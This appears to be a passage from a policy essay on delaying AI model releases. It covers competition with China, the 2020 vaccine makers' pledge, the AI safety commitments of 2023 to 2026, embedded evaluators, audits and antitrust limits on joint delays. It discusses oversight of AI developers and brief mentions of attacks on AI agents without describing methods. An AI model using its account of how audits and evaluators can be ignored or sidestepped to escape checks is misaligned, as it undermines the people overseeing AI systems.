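He challenges the first assumption by citing a performance measure on which the gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears so quickly, a country gains little by giving up safety to extend it. But these figures only cover the period up to early 2025, and they can also support the opposite conclusion. A country that is only a few months ahead could lose its lead during a three-month test. Even a few months' lead could be valuable for a flaw-finding model, because the country that has it first can repair its own systems first. That is a reason to give the model quickly to hospitals and other defenders, but it does not require a public release.

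Abiri disputes the second assumption, arguing that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation, so it may not apply to AI. The American releases of 2026 provide more direct evidence. Government restrictions delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days and made Fable 5 unavailable to customers for 18 days. Delays of that length are very unlikely to decide a competition between countries, although a slower procedure repeated for every model would have a larger effect.

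His main objection to the third assumption is that unsafe systems also help a country's enemies, who can steal, copy or misuse them. Publishing a model's weights gives a foreign laboratory the model. Even a hosted release lets that laboratory study the model's answers and train its own system on them. A developer that delays a release still has the model, can keep improving it and can share it with its own government. A country therefore loses much less of its technical lead by delaying a release than by delaying development. The developer does lose revenue and experience with users, both of which help it to build the next model.

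Competition with China is a much stronger argument against a long slowdown in development by one country alone than against a short delay before release. Gan's common rule would delay the most advanced systems by more than four years, and it binds only domestic laboratories. A foreign laboratory that continued at full speed would overtake them long before the delay ended. A three-month safety test before public release would not sacrifice the domestic laboratories' lead in this way, especially if vetted defenders could use the model in the meantime.

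## Release pledges among competitors

Competitors that would all gain by delaying release can promise to do so. The chief executives of nine companies developing COVID-19 vaccines made such a promise on 8 September 2020. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. In the text, which Pfizer published, they promised to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after showing safety and efficacy in a phase 3 trial that met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. Their other promises did not limit release. These were to put the safety of vaccinated people first, keep high standards in trials and manufacturing, and work towards a sufficient supply, including vaccines suitable for use worldwide.

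The companies were responding to pressure for a vaccine before the US presidential election on 3 November. On 30 August the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, had said the agency might authorise a vaccine without waiting for full phase 3 results. The day before the companies made their pledge, President Trump spoke of a vaccine "maybe before a special date", according to Dyer's BMJ news report *Covid-19*. Federal officials had told states to be ready to distribute a vaccine two days before the election, according to Good Morning America's *COVID-19 vaccine makers issue rare safety pledge*. In a poll that Dyer cites, 78% of Americans worried that politics was driving vaccine approval.

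Russia had already registered a vaccine, Sputnik V, on 11 August 2020, after trials on 76 volunteers with no placebo group. BGR's *Here's the safety pledge that 9 coronavirus vaccine makers just signed* (2020) notes that by September both Russia and China were giving people vaccines that had not finished their final tests. In results from Sputnik V's large trial, reported in February 2021, 16 of 14,964 vaccinated people had fallen ill, compared with 62 of 4,902 on placebo, an efficacy of about 92%. Outside scientists complained of inconsistencies in the published figures and a lack of access to the underlying data.

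If those figures are right, Russia's gamble succeeded, but data from 76 volunteers could not have shown in August that it would. Early registration also did not make people want the vaccine. In early 2021 the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that 62% of Russians were unwilling to take it, though general distrust of the government may explain much of this.

### What the signatories did

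None of the nine companies applied to the FDA before it had phase 3 results. AstraZeneca paused its trials in the week of the pledge so that an independent committee could review one participant's illness, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Nine Pharma CEOs Sign Pledge of Scientific Integrity for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020). Pfizer dropped a plan to look at its results after only 32 cases of COVID-19. It announced its first results, based on 94 cases, on 9 November, six days after the election, and applied for authorisation on 20 November. Moderna applied ten days later, and Johnson & Johnson in February 2021. Merck abandoned its vaccines in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses.

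AstraZeneca came closest to breaking the pledge. Britain authorised its vaccine on 30 December 2020 on combined results from trials in Britain and Brazil, in which some British volunteers had mistakenly received half the intended first dose. The regulator accepted the evidence, so the company kept its promise as written. In March 2021 the independent board overseeing its American trial told the company and US health officials that AstraZeneca's newly announced results might rest on outdated figures. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a US government research body, made the concern public, and within days AstraZeneca lowered its claimed efficacy from 79% to 76%.

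### Why the promise was easy to keep

A company that broke the pledge would have gained little, because the FDA was already asking for a phase 3 trial and could refuse an application without one. The makers of Sputnik V also needed FDA permission to sell in the United States, so they could not take American customers from a company that waited.

Outsiders could also check whether a company had kept its pledge. The FDA examines data on individual trial participants, and independent boards see the results before the company announces them. In September 2020 several vaccine makers published their trial protocols, which state in advance how many cases the trial needs and what counts as success. The correction to AstraZeneca's figures shows how quickly these checks could work.

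Finally, a harmful vaccine from one company would have made people suspicious of all the others. This helps explain why the companies wanted a joint pledge, but it explains less well why each one kept it. Suppose a failed vaccine would have cost the nine companies $9 billion in lost sales, shared equally. A company that could earn an extra $2 billion by rushing would lose only $1 billion if its vaccine failed, so it would still gain by breaking the pledge. The FDA removed that temptation, because a company could not earn the extra $2 billion without an authorisation.

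### Whether the pledge changed anything

The companies arguably promised little beyond what the FDA already asked of them. The pledge set no minimum efficacy or length of follow-up. Dyer notes that it did not commit the companies to publishing their trial data, and that it left them free to apply before the scheduled end of a trial if the early results were good, as Pfizer and Moderna later did. If the FDA had decided to accept weaker phase 3 results, the pledge would still have allowed the companies to apply.

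In the pledge's defence, the FDA's standard was less secure in September 2020 than it looks now. The agency had authorised hydroxychloroquine on thin evidence, its commissioner had exaggerated the benefits of convalescent plasma, and it had not yet issued the October guidance with its two-month rule. An official who wanted a vaccine before the election needed a company to hand over its data, and the nine companies had publicly refused to do so early. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist quoted by Dyer, said he had never seen drug companies "sort of protecting" the population from the government.

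It is harder to show that the pledge improved public trust. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they would probably or definitely take a vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in the week of the pledge, then rose to 60% in late November. Pfizer and Moderna had announced strong results before the November survey, which could explain the whole rise.

The pledge probably worked as insurance. The companies gave up almost nothing by making it, and it would have mattered most if the White House had pushed the FDA into lowering its standard. That did not happen, so nobody knows whether all nine would have kept their promise if breaking it had become profitable.

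### The AI pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven developers of frontier models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft and publish reports on what their models can do. But the commitments don't require a company to withhold a model, whatever the tests show. A developer could find that its model for finding software flaws helped criminals more than hospitals, and still release it after publishing that finding.

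At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025.

The weakness of these pledges is that each company sets its own threshold and can change it later. A vaccine maker could not have rewritten the FDA's definition of a successful trial, but Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause from its own framework in February 2026. Other developers' competitor clauses give them similar freedom.

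Companies have so far faced few consequences for breaking AI pledges. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and the model stayed on sale throughout.

### Studies that scored compliance

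*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023, based only on what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

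These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. It could still disclose that an outside firm had inspected its security, as companies do in other industries. Without such evidence, the public cannot tell whether a company is careful.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that adopted every best practice from the twelve frameworks would have reached only 52%. The study graded only the written frameworks, so a company that ignored a strong framework would still score well.

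Neither study tests the promise that matters most for early release, which is to withhold a model when its safeguards are inadequate. To test it, researchers would need to know which models came close to a company's limit and what its managers then decided. Companies rarely publish this. The public learned of OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, from a newspaper report.

### The pledges of 2026

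In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, it acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. The signatories promised nothing about their own companies' releases, so the statement is useful mainly as evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure that the race models describe.

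Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, which proposed three steps. The first, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, is to place independent evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's. They would assess the models, report incidents as they happen and check that staff follow the safety rules. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

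Embedded evaluators could provide the kind of checking that the vaccine pledge had and the earlier AI pledges lacked. They might have identified the source of the Hugging Face attack sooner than OpenAI did. But the promise to host them does not limit release. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, though those supervisors work for an authority that can order the bank to stop doing something. An AI company can ignore its evaluators' advice and might end the arrangement. The evaluators' main power would be to tell the public, if the contract allows it.

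The White House accord of 29 September calls for four layers of control. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists them as controls that track a model's behaviour during training and use, an internal team that verifies those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the auditor's reports and enforces repairs. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, along with OpenAI's president. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

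The accord does not require a company to finish its audit before releasing a model, or to withhold a model that fails. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose both. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, notes that the accord is 308 words long and uses "should" in place of firmer verbs, and argues that every signatory already operated these layers. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

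The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the White House set some on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet, CNA reports. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor saw enough or whether the minimum standards are any good.

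| Pledge | Does it limit release? | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine makers, 2020 | Yes, no application before phase 3 evidence | Regulators, using trial data | No authorisation and so no sales |
| White House commitments, 2023 | No, it requires tests but no particular result | No appointed body | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, above a level of risk that each company sets | No appointed body | Bad publicity |
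| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No, it asks governments to act | Nothing to check | None |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | No | Evaluators whom the company admits | A critical report, if the evaluator may publish it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | The company's own team, auditor and board committee | No formal penalty |

A breach of the later pledges might still have legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, and Baker Botts reports that the agency is investigating several AI developers for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face FTC action, but releasing a model after a bad audit would not break any promise in the accord.

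The investigation is also a sign that AI developers share the consequences of each other's failures, as the vaccine makers did. The July attack involved OpenAI's agents, but several companies now have to answer the FTC's questions. However, some of them, including Anthropic, had incidents of their own. Shared damage gives companies a reason to sign a pledge together, but the pledge may be harder to keep when developers don't need a regulator's approval to release their products.

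### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that fears losing customers can promise to wait only as long as its rivals do. In the earlier example of two developers selling to hospitals, each earned $50 million if both waited and $20 million if both released early, while a developer that released alone earned $65 million. Suppose each promises to wait unless it learns that the other is preparing to release, in which case it will release at the same time. A developer that cheats then earns $20 million if its rival notices in time and $65 million if not. If the chance of being noticed is *q*, cheating brings an average of

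20*q* + 65(1 − *q*) = 65 − 45*q*

When *q* is above one third, this is less than the $50 million from waiting. The checking has to give the rival enough warning, but it does not have to be perfect. A public launch cannot be hidden, but the hospitals may have signed their contracts by the time a rival reads the announcement. A release pledge therefore works much better if each developer must give advance notice, for instance by telling an evaluator 30 days before it offers the model to anyone.

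An evaluator would also have to look for less obvious breaches. A developer could give the unfinished model to a few favoured customers, call the release a pilot, or end the test early and declare it complete. Evaluators working inside both companies could confirm that the tests were still running without revealing either company's results to the other.

A pledge is also less likely to take effect when more companies must sign it. Suppose six developers each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing to wait. If all six must sign, the pledge has a 0.8⁶, or 26%, chance of taking effect. If five signatures are enough, the chance rises to 66%. But a sixth company that doesn't sign could take customers from the others, so the lower threshold is safe only if that company is small, well behind or unable to sell the product for other reasons.

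Amodei's second step is a conditional arrangement of this kind among companies in democratic countries. Under the checkpoints Holland & Knight describe, a model that showed a certain ability, such as exploiting software flaws by itself at a given success rate, would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer could improve it further or release it. This would limit release more clearly than anything the companies have signed. The third step extends coordination to non-democratic governments, with inspections to verify compliance.

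The Chinese state newspaper China Daily criticised the plan as a club with "membership rules" written before the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chinese developers have little reason to follow rules they had no part in writing, and American companies could use that as a reason to leave the pledge if Chinese developers stay out.

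### Whether competitors may agree to delay a product

A developer may lawfully delay its own model for as long as it likes, but an agreement between competitors to delay their models may violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a plain limit on output, and that a safety motive would then be unlikely to make it lawful.

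In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's safety defence of its ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. A developer that says competition makes AI unsafe makes a similar argument, though the engineers' ban suppressed price competition and a temporary delay for tests need not.

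Lawyers disagree about how far the precedent reaches. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints. This doctrine allows restrictions that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies damaged their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented a plan to develop safety procedures together, with later releases as a side effect.

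For the hospital models, the distinction would make an agreement to run a joint three-month test and release nothing until it ends easier to defend in court than an agreement simply to release nothing before June. The delay would be the same, but only the first agreement includes a joint project that requires it. The agreement would be much harder to defend if it continued after the test or covered products the test did not examine.

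Common safety standards can also break competition law by being too low. The European Commission fined car makers that had cooperated on exhaust-cleaning technology the equivalent of about $1 billion for then agreeing not to clean exhaust fumes better than the law required. AI developers that agreed on a minimum level of testing would have to leave each company free to do more.

American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that companies need not wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulation and an exemption, because the combination could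 protect them from new competitors (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concrete concern.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that existing antitrust rules give companies the most assurance when they share technical information. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share such information about cyber threats without breaking the law. By the same reasoning, AI developers can probably share jailbreaks, incident reports and defences. Discussing release dates is riskier, because companies compete on them. The Biden administration withdrew the agencies' broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and a replacement was still in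 preparation this summer.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies could settle much of this without a new law. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of competition lawyers and economists, most of whom opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to say what they would allow. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that kept rivals out.

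The US Department of Justice can respond quickly when competitors ask whether a planned collaboration raises antitrust concerns. In March 2020 it promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and that July it cleared a group of drug makers to exchange information about factories that could make antibody treatments. AI developers could ask in the same way about a short, specific release delay, with an outside evaluator collecting the sensitive information so that rivals don't see it.

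Such a letter would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok, also called xAI) in a federal court in California, claiming that the public endorsements of Amodei's essay amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down alone. They may struggle to prove an agreement, since executives who praise an essay have not necessarily promised each other anything. But successful plaintiffs in such cases can recover three times their losses, so a company's lawyers have reason to advise against even a sensible pledge.

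The vaccine makers faced less antitrust risk because their promise to meet a standard the FDA already applied did not keep any product off the market. A government can give AI developers similar protection by setting the release condition itself. Companies may lobby together for such a rule, and a company that delays a release because the law requires it is not acting on an agreement with its rivals.
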